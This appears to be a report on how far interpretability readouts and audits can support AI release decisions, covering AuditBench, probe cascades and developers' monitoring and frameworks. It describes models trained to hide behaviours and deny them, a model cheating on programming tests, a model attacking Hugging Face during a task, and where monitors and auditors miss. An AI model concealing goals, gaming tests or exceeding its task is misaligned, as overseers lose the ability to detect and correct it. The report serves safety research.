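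The researchers then combined the probe with a larger model in a *cascade*. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is low and as an attack if the score is high. Requests with scores in between go to the larger model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. One cascade did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

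The cascade improves decisions about uncertain cases, but it cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes, because an attack that scores low enough never reaches the larger model. For a release decision, where a miss may be much more serious, the developer could also send a random sample of low-scoring cases for review. The sample would also provide an estimate of how many attacks the probe confidently misses.

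Anthropic has built a similar system. Its probes read all of a model's layers and check both requests and answers for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological risks, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers. Both companies' systems address misuse, and neither study examines whether a model could learn to evade a probe through reinforcement learning. Their success shows that probes are practical to run at scale, but it gives little reason to trust a probe that finds no problem with a model's own goals.

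### Do internal tools help auditors?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could find an unknown fault in a model, a task closer to a release decision. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

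For each behaviour, the researchers made four versions of the model. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by doing this and also penalising confessions. Adding the penalty was more effective.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under study and, in most tests, use one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

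With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. In this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings for a text, the model under study continued them, and the agent read the results. The same technique without the helper did no better than chat, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

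Five tools did use the models' internals. Some reported what the activations seemed to represent, and others changed the activations to draw out the hidden behaviour. Their average effect on the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models:

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 percentage points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
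| Example conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

The internal tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who had tested an internal tool only on the easiest kind of model would have greatly overestimated how much it would help on the hardest.

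Some successes don't show up in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when asked about specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the model found this in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into features people can often interpret, raised this to 8 by pointing the agent towards AI policy. An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in plain language, raised it to 14. However, two tools that only generated varied text each raised it to 15, so access to the model's internals helped but wasn't necessary.

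Tools can also mislead an auditor. One method pushed the models' activations towards honesty, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. An auditor who gets a confession by changing a model's activations should look for the same fault in the unmodified model.

A tool may produce relevant evidence without helping the agent that uses it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In one audit, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. A readout's accuracy on labelled examples therefore does not show how much it will improve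 an audit.

Separate audits may be better than one auditor with more tools. Agents given reports from Petri, an automated testing system, found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using only chat. But they found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. If a developer ran one audit of each kind and the runs were independent, at least one would find the deference about 74% of the time and the concern for animals about 97%. The developer would have more guesses to investigate, but one auditor's leads wouldn't distract the other auditor.

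The AuditBench figures are a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe. Even with the best tool, the agent missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs. If such an audit found nothing, a 1% initial probability that the model has a hidden behaviour would fall only to about 0.42%, assuming no false alarms. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

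Adding a readout to the audit would help, but probably not enough for a demanding decision. Suppose the readout misses 50% of hidden goals with 3% false alarms, roughly the typical *Telling FIBS* result after conversion from AUROC. If its misses were independent of the audit's, together they would miss 21% of hidden goals, and two clean results would lower a 1% probability of a hidden goal to about 1 in 460. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, together they would miss 33%, and the probability would fall to about 1 in 290. Neither result meets even a target of 1 in 1,000, though this is only an illustration because the two studies tested different models.

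Results could be better or worse in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better. But their models learned one narrow behaviour through fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a goal that developed gradually in ordinary training.

### How developers use internal evidence

Developers currently use readouts mostly to decide what to investigate. Anthropic used them in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to help interpret transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. OpenAI has made activation probes part of its internal monitoring.

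In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after one of its models attacked the open-source platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.

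OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers in this process as of October: activation probes first, then a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The audits are especially important because they can reveal cases the system missed, which a review of alarms alone would not.

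OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes this monitoring as part of a wider approach. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment for outside users. A readout can be part of this approach without having to justify a release on its own.

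In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such assessors could check a readout's miss rate on cases that its builders had not seen.

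### Does anyone require a particular miss rate?

No numerical standard appears to exist for internal evidence in release decisions. OpenAI's published rules for accepting risk do not set a maximum miss rate, a minimum coverage or a minimum number of test cases for a readout. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks from the company's most capable models, so the company's leaders must judge what is sufficient.

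OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is more detailed. It counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also sets out levels of ability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control. But whether a model has reached a level is a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. The levels for loss of control, the risk most relevant to hidden goals, remain exploratory except those for AI that improves itself.

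Two of the framework's rules would suit readouts well even without a number. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level of ability because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A developer who applied the same caution to hidden goals would not release a model just because a weak readout found none. The framework also requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For a readout, these would include updating the model or using it in a new role.

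OpenAI wrote the framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework mentions no required accuracy for readouts, which is indirect evidence that neither the act nor the code sets one. There could still be a requirement elsewhere, or an internal limit that another company has not published.

Common standards were still under discussion in late 2026. OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, industry standards, and internationally compatible ways to measure capabilities and manage risk. It also supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Until such rules specify what evidence is enough, each developer has to decide for itself how much error to tolerate, and outsiders can judge that decision only if the developer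 publishes it.
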